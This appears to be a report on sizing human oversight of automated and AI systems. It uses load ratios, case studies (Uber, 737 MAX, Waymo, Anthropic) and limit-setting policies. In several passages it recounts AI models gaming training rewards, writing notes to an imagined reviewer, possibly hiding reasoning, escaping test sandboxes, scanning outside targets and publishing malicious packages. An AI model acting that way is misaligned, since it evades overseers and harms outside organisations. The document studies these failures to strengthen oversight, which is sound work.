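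### Uber's test cars

In September and October 2017, Uber's self-driving unit cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes both the crash and the staffing change.

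Previously, one operator watched the road, ready to take over, while another noted unusual events on a laptop. After the change, a single operator did both jobs, using a tablet that simplified the notes. Uber told investigators that this allowed it to run more test cars.

Watching the road takes a person's whole attention for the full hour. If the notes take another three minutes, two operators have 63 minutes of work and 120 minutes of attention, a load ratio of 0.53. One operator has the same work but only 60 minutes of attention, a ratio of 1.05. Taking notes faster can't bring that ratio below 1, because any glance at the tablet is time away from the road.

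So the ratio doubled about five months before the crash. Uber's managers knew about the change because they had made it, and according to Green in *Death By Uber 3*, some employees had warned against it. Of the three failures, this one fits the indicator best.

Yet the operator was not overloaded that night. The tablet had no alerts for her and she entered no notes. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. About six seconds before the impact she looked down again, and she looked up with one second left. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

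The NTSB attributes her distraction to complacency, the tendency to watch an automated system less closely when it rarely fails. She had completed that route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. It also concluded that removing the second operator had removed a safeguard. A colleague in the next seat could have spotted the pedestrian, and few people would watch television instead of the road with a colleague beside them. The staffing change probably contributed to the crash more by removing a companion than by adding work.

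The single operator mattered so much because Uber had also removed other safeguards. It had switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking to avoid radar interference, and Uber's software did not brake hard once a crash was unavoidable. Volvo's simulations suggest that the factory system might have prevented the collision or reduced its force.

Uber had a more direct indicator available. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. It recorded only the checks that found an offence, so nobody can calculate what share of checks found one.

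Regular checks would have been cheap. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Watching five random minutes of each operator's driving every week would have taken

$$254 \times 5 = 1{,}270 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 80 minutes per supervisor. Such a check would very likely have caught anyone who regularly spent a third of the time looking down. Investigators found no sign that anybody had ever reviewed this operator's recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed cameras that alert the car and a supervisor when an operator looks away for several seconds.

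### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017 under a system that lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the regulator's behalf. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw a far larger number of these employees.

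Anyone at the FAA or Boeing could have counted both groups in any year, but a single headcount can't show a doubling, and headcount is a poor substitute for load. To calculate a load ratio, the FAA would have needed to know how many hours it took to review the work it kept and to check a sample of the work it delegated. Without those figures for several years before 2017, the chosen indicator can't be used to measure the Boeing case.

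The headcount also could not have distinguished the MAX from Boeing's other airliners, because the same arrangement covered them all. FreightWaves' *Experts’ review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX* reports that an official committee defended delegation and warned that radical changes could jeopardise the "remarkable level of safety" that aviation had reached. The committee had a point, since a small staff had overseen many Boeing employees through years of very safe flying. But that record may also mean that such limited oversight had not yet faced a serious test.

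After an 18-month investigation, a House of Representatives committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", as quoted by AVweb. The details suggest that more reviewers would have helped only a little. In an internal test, a Boeing pilot took 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and found the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had concealed this test data, according to a letter from US Senator Grassley to the FAA. Boeing also did not classify the software as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer FAA scrutiny.

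Boeing could therefore influence what its own regulator looked at, which the load formula represents as the share of work sent to review. If the party under review can change that share, reviewers may have plenty of time and still never see the dangerous item. Adding reviewers also does little good if managers ignore them, and Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

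Other warnings about Boeing included its repeated failure to correct known deficiencies in its quality assurance, which led to a 2015 settlement with the FAA, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Aviation Administration Oversight of Boeing*. Overdue corrections are the kind of indicator that deteriorated at Texas City. But Boeing's mostly concerned quality management, and the MAX had a design flaw that would have been present even in a carefully manufactured plane.

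The thin staffing, then, accompanied the failure and may have made it easier, but it was not the main cause.

### Waymo's remote assistants

When the software in one of Waymo's driverless taxis is uncertain what to do, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and answers. According to Waymo's latest staffing disclosure, *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. By comparison, Uber's test programme had one person per car when one of its cars killed someone.

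Waymo's cars nevertheless crash much less often than people do. Waymo compares its record of 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with what human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

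Waymo did the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal regulator, and it publishes enough for others to repeat the calculation. The figures for human drivers exclude motorways and include an estimate of injury crashes not reported to the police. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. These limits affect the exact percentages but are unlikely to explain differences this large.

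A small team can safely support many Waymo cars because nobody on it has to act within seconds. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. Each car does all its own driving, including emergency braking, and if an answer is slow to arrive, the car waits. At Uber, the operator had to do the emergency braking, so a few seconds of inattention were enough to kill someone. A company can tell which arrangement it has by asking what happens if the person doesn't respond for a minute.

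Cars per assistant is also a different measure from load. In the same week of February, Waymo provided about 400,000 rides. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, so the load ratio reaches 1 only if the average ride needs

$$\frac{11{,}760 \times 60}{400{,}000} \approx 1.8 \text{ minutes}$$

of help. If one ride in ten needs one minute, the ratio is about 0.06. Outsiders can't work out the true figure, because Waymo and six other companies refused to say how often their assistants intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

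On 20 December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But from about 5 p.m. requests came in faster than assistants could answer them. Cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion until Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

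In a later filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, some of which had other causes. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Fortune (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure.

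A weekly ratio would barely have changed during the surge in requests. Suppose that requests normally fill 20% of the assistants' time and that a power cut makes them eight times as frequent. The ratio jumps to 1.6, and the wait grows by 0.6 minutes every minute. After 55 minutes, a new request waits 33 minutes. But if the surge ends then, the average ratio for the week is only 0.21. A company whose agents can all need help at once should therefore also measure its busiest ten minutes, and calculate the load for events that would affect every agent together. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests.

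An assistant's wrong answer can be dangerous even when it is safe for the car to wait for one. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. Its software prompted an assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account and gives no reason for the mistake. Waymo says its cars can reject an assistant's advice, but this car did not. The staffing ratio doesn't measure such errors. To find them, the company would have to test its assistants on questions with known answers.

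The safety record so far also doesn't guarantee that the arrangement will work at a larger scale. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,000 cars by October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. At 43 cars per assistant, the larger fleet would require about 470 assistants on duty. Waymo may manage with far fewer if its cars need help less often, but it hasn't published the rate of help requests or a newer staffing figure.

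### A false belief that no ratio would reveal

Anthropic's models broke into real systems in 2026 after the company and its testing partner wrongly believed that the test machines were offline. Extra reviewers might have caught the break-ins sooner, but a low load ratio would not have revealed the mistaken belief. A low ratio might not have helped reviewers much either, because the test instructions said there was no internet access, and a person reading the records could easily have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise.

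In 2015, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposed a method for finding indicators of this kind of problem. Its premise is that many accidents happen because an assumption behind the safety measures was wrong from the start, or stopped being true as the system and its surroundings changed. A team begins with the losses it wants to prevent, works out which conditions could lead to them, and lists the controls that prevent those conditions. It then writes down what must be true for each control to work.

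The team then plans what to do about each assumption. A *shaping action* helps keep it true, and a *hedging action* limits the harm if it turns out to be false. A *signpost* is an event after which the team must re-examine the assumption. Between signposts, someone checks at regular intervals that it still holds. Leveson advises against ranking assumptions by their estimated probability of failing, because people are bad at judging how likely rare events are. She prefers to ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail and how bad that would be.

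For Anthropic's tests, the loss is harm to an outside organisation, and the control is an isolated network. The assumption is that no machine the model can use has a route to the internet. The plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Shaping action | Block all outgoing traffic except to addresses that someone has approved |
| Check before a run | Try to open an outside web page from the test machine, and cancel the run if it loads |
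| Check during a run | Count connections to outside addresses, and stop the run at the first one |
| Hedging action | Tell the model exactly which systems it may attack |
| Signpost | Repeat all checks after a change of partner, network or model |
| Responsibility | Name one person at each company who must confirm the result |

In one incident Anthropic describes, the model scanned roughly 9,000 outside targets. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded within about an hour. A check that stops a run at the first outside connection would have ended both incidents almost immediately.

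Checks before and during a run catch different problems. Anthropic's machines had an open connection, which trying to load a web page beforehand would probably have revealed in seconds. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw, so the page could have failed to load and left the testers wrongly confident that the models were contained. Only a check during the run could have caught that escape.

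Anthropic's July review missed the January break-in because of a related assumption. It covered only runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Selecting runs by their network records, where these exist, would have been safer.

The same method suggests a cheap check for each of the other cases:

| Case | Assumption | A check that was possible at the time |
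|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Annual income divided by 26 is close to what people earned each fortnight | Compare it with the payslips in a few hundred old files |
| Uber | The operator will be watching when the car needs help | Review short clips from the camera in each car |
| 737 MAX | Pilots will respond to the software within a few seconds | Time pilots in a simulator |
| Waymo | Requests for help will not all arrive at once | Simulate a power cut across a city |

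The method's obvious weakness is that somebody has to think of the assumption. A large deployment may rest on hundreds, and the important ones stand out in this table only because they have already failed. The method also doesn't help when people know the answer and keep it quiet. Boeing had timed a pilot, and Australian officials had received legal advice. In 2024, an expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA found that employees still questioned whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. A company that lists its assumptions should therefore also decide who outside the project team will see the results of the checks.

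### Hindsight and selection

In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told different groups that it had ended in different ways. Each group tended to think its ending had been likely all along. The same bias affects tests against past failures. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* draws on more than 958,000 government documents and 303 hours of hearings. An investigator who knows what happened can find clear warnings in a collection that size, but a manager at the time would have seen them among thousands of other messages.

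Hindsight also influences the choice of indicator. For Uber, one could count operators per car, cars per supervisor, hours per shift, miles per week or many other things. Suppose there are 20 candidates, and each has a 10% chance of doubling in the year before the crash for unrelated reasons. If they move independently, the chance that at least one doubles is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

so an investigator would usually find something. That is why the tester has to choose the indicator first.

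Selection bias is harder to avoid, because governments write long reports about failures and almost nobody writes one about a department that automated its reviews and did fine. Uber's change applied to all 40 of its cars in Tempe, and one of them had a fatal crash. Other organisations may have doubled their load ratios in the same years without harm, but they don't appear in the record. One rare documented example is the software company that He and colleagues studied, where load per reviewer doubled while the share of reverts stayed flat. It would count as a false alarm unless the harm has yet to appear.

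### How much four cases can show

Under the chosen rule, the ratio gave a warning for Robodebt and Uber but was not measurable for the 737 MAX. Waymo's fleet grew by a third between February and October 2026. If the number of assistants and the rate of requests stayed the same, the load ratio changed too little to trigger a warning. That would be correct if the outcome being tested is crashes, but a missed failure if it is blocked streets. The tester should have defined the outcome beforehand.

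Even if the indicator had gone off in all three failures and not for Waymo, that would prove little. An indicator that went off in three of the four cases at random would match all four outcomes one time in four. With four failures and four successes, a perfect match would happen by chance only once in 70 times, but real indicators are rarely perfect. Even a split as convincing-looking as the one in the invented table of 40 deployments, or a more uneven one, would occur by chance in one direction or the other about 6% of the time.

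To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference (a 40% failure rate against 10%) at the 5% level, a tester would need about

$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9)}{(0.4-0.1)^2} \approx 29$$

deployments in each group. That is within reach of a large bank with hundreds of agents, if it starts from an inventory of everything that was running on some past date and counts smaller failures as well as disasters.

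A few cases can still disprove general claims. Waymo refutes the idea that one person can't safely serve dozens of machines, and Robodebt shows that a load ratio can fall to nearly zero because an organisation has stopped checking. The cases also suggest a more specific hypothesis to test on a larger set, which is that thin human oversight is most dangerous where harm follows quickly if a person fails to act and where no other safeguard would prevent it.

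## Setting limits and deciding in advance what they trigger

The evidence so far doesn't show at what load ratio an AI deployment becomes dangerous. A company can still set a *limit*, an indicator value chosen in advance that requires a stated action when reached. To choose the limit, the company needs to know how long work may wait for review, how fast the load is growing and how long each remedy takes.

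### Working backwards from the remedy

Suppose the online retailer wants refunds to wait no more than about 12 minutes for review on average. With five reviewers sharing a queue, it has to keep its load ratio at or below 0.90. If load grows by a fraction $g$ each month and a new reviewer takes $L$ months to recruit and train, the retailer must start recruiting when the ratio reaches

$$\text{limit} = \frac{0.90}{(1+g)^L}$$

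| Time to add a reviewer | Limit at 5% monthly growth | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 3 months | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| 6 months | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

A company with 20% growth and a six-month wait for new reviewers would have to start recruiting while its reviewers were busy less than a third of the time. Few managers would approve that, so the company should plan to slow its agents instead.

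The limit also needs a margin for error. In the insurer's timed sample, the true load could have been 13% higher than the estimate. With the same uncertainty, 10% growth and three months to add a reviewer, the retailer should divide 0.68 by 1.13 and start recruiting at 0.60. It also has to hire enough people. If two new reviewers start when the ratio is 0.90, the ratio falls only to 0.64, which is still above 0.60, so the retailer has to start recruiting again.

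Slowing the agent takes a day, so the limit for that action can sit right at 0.90. The retailer's full plan might look like this:

| Limit | Action | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Load ratio reaches 0.60 | Add capacity: recruit two reviewers | Three months |
| Load ratio reaches 0.90 | Slow intake: cap the agent at 1,125 decisions a day | One day |
| A refund has waited two days for review | Narrow permissions: take disputes over expensive goods away from the agent | One day |
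| Reviewers find fewer than 15 of 30 seeded errors | Freeze: stop the agent until reviewers pass a new test | Minutes |

Taking the disputes away from the agent halves the reviewers' work, although other staff then have to decide those claims from scratch. Requiring approval for more of the agent's actions would also narrow its permissions, but it would worsen the shortage of reviewers because each approval is another review.

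The freeze depends on a test of reviewers because a high load ratio alone doesn't show that they are missing errors. If their true detection rate is 70%, bad luck would trigger a freeze in less than 1% of tests. Keeping false alarms this rare makes a real decline easier to miss. If the detection rate fell to 50%, a single test would trigger the freeze only 43% of the time.

Freezes also create backlogs. If the retailer stops its agent for five days, 6,000 claims pile up. Its reviewers can support 1,250 decisions a day, but 1,200 new claims arrive each day, so clearing the backlog would take 120 working days. The plan therefore has to name who will handle claims during a freeze. Google Cloud (2018) acknowledges that a month without software releases may be unacceptable and suggests slowing releases instead.

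### Who decides, and who may overrule

Once an indicator passes its limit, the planned action should start automatically unless someone with authority stops it. Otherwise managers will debate whether the limit matters just when they are busiest. HSE's rule is that the person responsible for the work should not set the limit, and that person should not be able to waive it either.

*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a global bank that assigns each AI use to a high, medium or low risk tier. For each use, a committee records the mandatory controls and who may approve changes to the model. The bank built these rules into its credit-approval software, so lending staff cannot skip a step. Exceptions need explicit approval from both the business and risk sides.

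The retailer could let any reviewer slow or stop the agent but require signatures from both the head of operations and the head of risk to waive a limit. Each waiver should include a reason, go to the board and expire after two weeks. The head of risk should not also be responsible for increasing the agent's output, since that would make their signature a weak check.

### Most alarms will be false

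Consider 100 team-quarters, such as 25 teams followed for a year, and suppose that four of them precede an incident. An indicator that catches 75% of the four gives three true alarms. If it also flags 20% of the other 96, it gives about 19 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is true is

$$\frac{3}{3+19.2} \approx 0.14$$

The indicator is still informative, because a flagged quarter is about ten times as likely to precede an incident as an unflagged one.

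Whether an alarm justifies a response depends on how much working time the response takes. Suppose an engineer from another team spends two days checking a sample of the flagged team's work. Checking after all 22 alarms then takes 44 working days, or about 15 for each true alarm, which is a small loss compared with a serious incident. A two-week freeze that idles a team of ten loses 100 working days. Twenty-two freezes lose 2,200 days, or more than 700 for each true alarm, and some of those incidents might happen anyway once the freeze ends.

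The company can use the engineer's quick check to decide whether to freeze. If the engineer confirms 90% of the true alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones, 2.7 true alarms and 1.9 false ones remain, so a freeze would be justified more often than not. This works only if the check and the indicator are wrong in different cases, so the engineer should examine the team's work instead of recalculating its load ratio.

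A higher limit also reduces false alarms, but it misses more incidents. A limit that catches two of the four incidents and flags 5% of the other quarters gives two true alarms and about five false ones. A company can use both limits for the same indicator, so that crossing the lower one triggers a check and crossing the higher one triggers a cap on the agent.

Google Cloud describes a similar sequence in a set of hypothetical scenarios about unreliable online services. First, an automated alert goes to the engineers who run the service. If they can't fix the problem alone, they ask the service's developers for help. They block new releases only when the service has used up a month's allowance of errors and nobody has found the cause.

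### Error budgets

Google calls this allowance an *error budget*. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) gives a model policy for an online game. If the game must answer 99.9% of requests correctly, its budget is the remaining 0.1%. With a million requests in four weeks, that is 1,000 errors.

When errors over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs. It resumes once the service meets its target again. Halting changes makes sense because changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages. The team may still work on new features if the errors came from elsewhere, such as a company-wide network failure. If people disagree about the calculation or the required action, the chief technology officer decides.

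An error budget relies on a lagging indicator, since each error has already affected a player. The budget works because errors are frequent enough to count and small enough to tolerate, and because the team acts before the errors add up to something worse. Serious mistakes by AI agents may be too rare or too harmful to manage with an error budget.

The insurer could instead budget for missing reviews. Suppose it lets 2% of the changes that affect several systems go live without the reading time they need, which is three of December's 160. When a fourth goes live, the agent may make no more changes of this kind until the engineers have properly reviewed all four. The number of changes released without enough review is a leading indicator because it can rise before any of them harms anyone. The engineers actually gave each change about 30 minutes instead of the 135 it needed, so they would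 have used up the month's budget on the first day.

### Pairing risk with control

Error budgets limit how much may go wrong. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes limits that depend on how well the safeguards work. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of how dangerous an AI model is, such as its score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet a matching threshold. If the company can't achieve that, it puts development on hold.

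In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer must maintain a specified level of security once its model scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks. The requirement is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They concede that such numerical links are still hard to establish.

The link is easier to calculate for ordinary software faults. Suppose the insurer will tolerate $T$ faults a month in live software. If its agent makes $N$ changes a month and a fraction $f$ of them contain a fault, review must catch at least this share of the faults:

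$$d = 1 - \frac{T}{Nf}$$

If one change in a hundred is faulty and the tolerance is five faults a month, review must catch 69% of faults at 1,600 changes a month and 79% at 2,400. The insurer's engineers and an automated reviewer together would catch about 70%, so the agent may not go up to 2,400. That estimate comes from only 30 seeded errors, so a cautious manager would conclude that even 1,600 is too many.

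The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies similar logic to the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that signs to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model hasn't reached. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier will require and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. This estimate serves the same purpose as the retailer's warning time, since safeguards take time to build.

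The company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that underestimate the model and for safeguards that people get around. The code also suggests giving the job of monitoring risk to an executive who does not run research or product development.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies still choose their own level of acceptable risk under the code. Defining the tiers in advance at least keeps them from adjusting that level just before a release.

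Vague wording can make it unclear which safeguards a limit triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 6% for its control indicators. The company had promised "rigorous security protocols" for models with advanced capabilities, but it had not defined "rigorous" or systematically matched its safeguards to capability levels.

Basing a limit on a poor risk indicator is harmful. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Developers would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supports shared measures but objects that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in later training.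 Developers could therefore stay within the limit while making their models more capable by other means.

### Anthropic's freeze in April 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. A badly designed one may reward cheating, for example by letting a model pass a coding test without solving the problem.

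Faults had already affected a model by then. In February, while training Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. It was also adding too many disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. The company discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version of the model and changed the environments.

Software checked every environment before and during training, but a person had to judge each one it flagged. By spring, faults were appearing faster than staff could fix or remove them. Anthropic also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which could teach them to hide it.

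In April the company froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and asked the teams that owned environments to test and repair them. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from rewarding cheating to containing tasks that didn't work. Every environment that needed fixing had to pass a new certification before a model could train on it again.

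That month Anthropic also began a wider push on security. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic imposed the freeze when its output of environments was growing faster than its capacity to vet them, which a load ratio is meant to detect. But it had already seen models learn to cheat, so the freeze was partly a response to failure. The company doesn't mention a limit fixed in advance, and it gives no figures for how many environments it produced or could vet. Outsiders therefore can't tell how overloaded the reviewers were or whether the company could have acted months earlier.

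It is also unclear how much harm the freeze prevented. Anthropic suspects that its work on the environments may have averted worse incidents. To see what could have happened without it, the company trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that flawed environments can do serious damage, but training on 80 of them together is an extreme case.

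The account comes from Anthropic itself, which published it a month after disclosing that its models had broken into real systems. The break-ins took place in outside partners' evaluations, which a limit on training environments would not have covered and which the spring work on monitoring had also missed.

### How people get around limits

Even a well-chosen limit can stop working once people have a reason to avoid what it triggers. The simplest way for them to avoid it is to dismiss the alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer. Reviewers can easily acquire this habit, because when 19 of every 22 alarms are false, someone who dismisses them all without looking is right 86% of the time. A rising share of dismissals, or very quick ones, would be a warning sign. A second person can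 check the first reviewer's judgment by re-examining a random sample of flags without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

People can also relabel work as low risk. Suppose the insurer's engineers record half of December's 160 changes affecting several systems as changes within one system. The calculated review load falls from 800 hours to 667, although the work is the same. The records would show a sudden shift towards the easier class. To check whether the labels are wrong, someone outside the team could reclassify 30 random changes from that class. Eighty of its 560 changes would have the wrong label, so the sample should contain about four of them.

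If managers set a target for how quickly reviews finish, reviewers can meet it by reading less. When Meta (2022) set out to reduce the time code changes spent waiting for review, it also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, because rubber-stamping would reduce that time. A change can be open on a screen while nobody reads it, so a company should also seed errors to check whether reviewers still find faults.

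The most damaging evasion is to set a limit according to the staff available. Staff at U.S. Bank investigated alerts from software that flagged possible money laundering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from 2009 to 2014 the bank capped the number of alerts at what these staff could handle. In tests of a few transactions that fell outside the cap, the bank regularly found that it should have reported more than 25% to the authorities, and sometimes as many as 80%.

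The bank stopped the tests instead of hiring more staff. It had kept its workload under control on paper by sending less work to review, and it hid this from its regulator. Its parent company later agreed to pay $528 million. When the bank reanalysed just the six months before it changed its practices, it found another 24,179 alerts and filed 2,121 reports of suspicious activity.

FinCEN, the US agency that fights money laundering, also penalised one of the bank's officials personally. His subordinates and regulators had warned him that capping alerts was dangerous. A company should therefore keep sampling the work that falls below its review limit. The results should go to internal auditors or the board, and the managers who would have to pay for more reviewers should not be able to end the sampling.

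A company may also have good reasons to relax a limit. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer rose by 51% in a year while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta now lets software approve some changes that a statistical model rates as low risk. An agent may submit a type of routine change for automatic approval only if that type has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and engineers have rarely undone such changes. Meta also caps how many of these changes can go live in a day and can pause or permanently block a type that causes trouble.

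Meta then relaxed the limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Engineers reverted changes reviewed by the system a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These rates are weak evidence that the new limit is safe, because the system is designed to pick safe changes and should have lower rates even if the limit is too loose. The figures also cover all 535,000 changes the system reviewed, not just those the new limit let in. A better check would compare incidents among the newly eligible changes with incidents among similar changes that people reviewed.

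When a company raises a limit to meet a deadline, it usually does so shortly before a release and without new evidence. It can guard against this by having changes to a limit take effect only in the next quarter. Urgent exceptions then have to go through the waiver process, where the board can see how often managers ask for them. The company should also keep calculating how often it would have exceeded the old limit.

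### Using each incident to revise the indicators

After every incident or near miss, investigators should ask which indicator moved beforehand, which should have moved, and what the company should add or drop. The insurer could start with October's near miss, when a clerk caught a change that would have paid some claims twice:

| Question | Finding | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Which indicator moved? | Average reading time had been below the necessary half hour since May | Set a limit that slows the agent |
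| Which should have moved? | The detection rate for faults in payment code, which nobody measured | Add seeded payment errors to the quarterly test |
| Which gave false comfort? | The share of changes reviewed stayed at 100% | Drop it, or count only reviews that took long enough |
| What caught the fault? | A clerk noticed odd totals by chance | Compare payment totals automatically before each release |

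As in a backward test, the investigators should use only figures that were available at the time. They also shouldn't drop an indicator because it missed one incident. An indicator that catches 75% of incidents will miss one in four, so the company needs a running record of each indicator's hits, misses and false alarms.

The EU code calls for companies to reassess their safety frameworks after serious incidents or near misses that suggest unacceptable risk. Companies' reports on serious incidents must include a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. Lanzolla and colleagues add that someone must be explicitly responsible for turning the lessons from incidents into new thresholds and controls.

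Indicators can also trigger postmortems. Under Google's sample policy, a team must hold one if a single incident uses more than 20% of its four-week error budget, which is 200 errors in Thurgood's example. The postmortem must produce at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. The insurer could investigate whenever reviewers miss an unusually high number of seeded errors, even if no real fault has caused harm.

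Investigators find it easier to add indicators than to drop them, but each new one brings false alarms. If a company has five indicators that each flag 20% of quiet quarters independently of one another, the share of quiet quarters with at least one alarm is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

If alarms go off in two thirds of uneventful quarters, people will soon learn to ignore them. Before adding a sixth indicator, the company should look among the existing five for one that has repeatedly failed to move before incidents or that duplicates another, and drop it.
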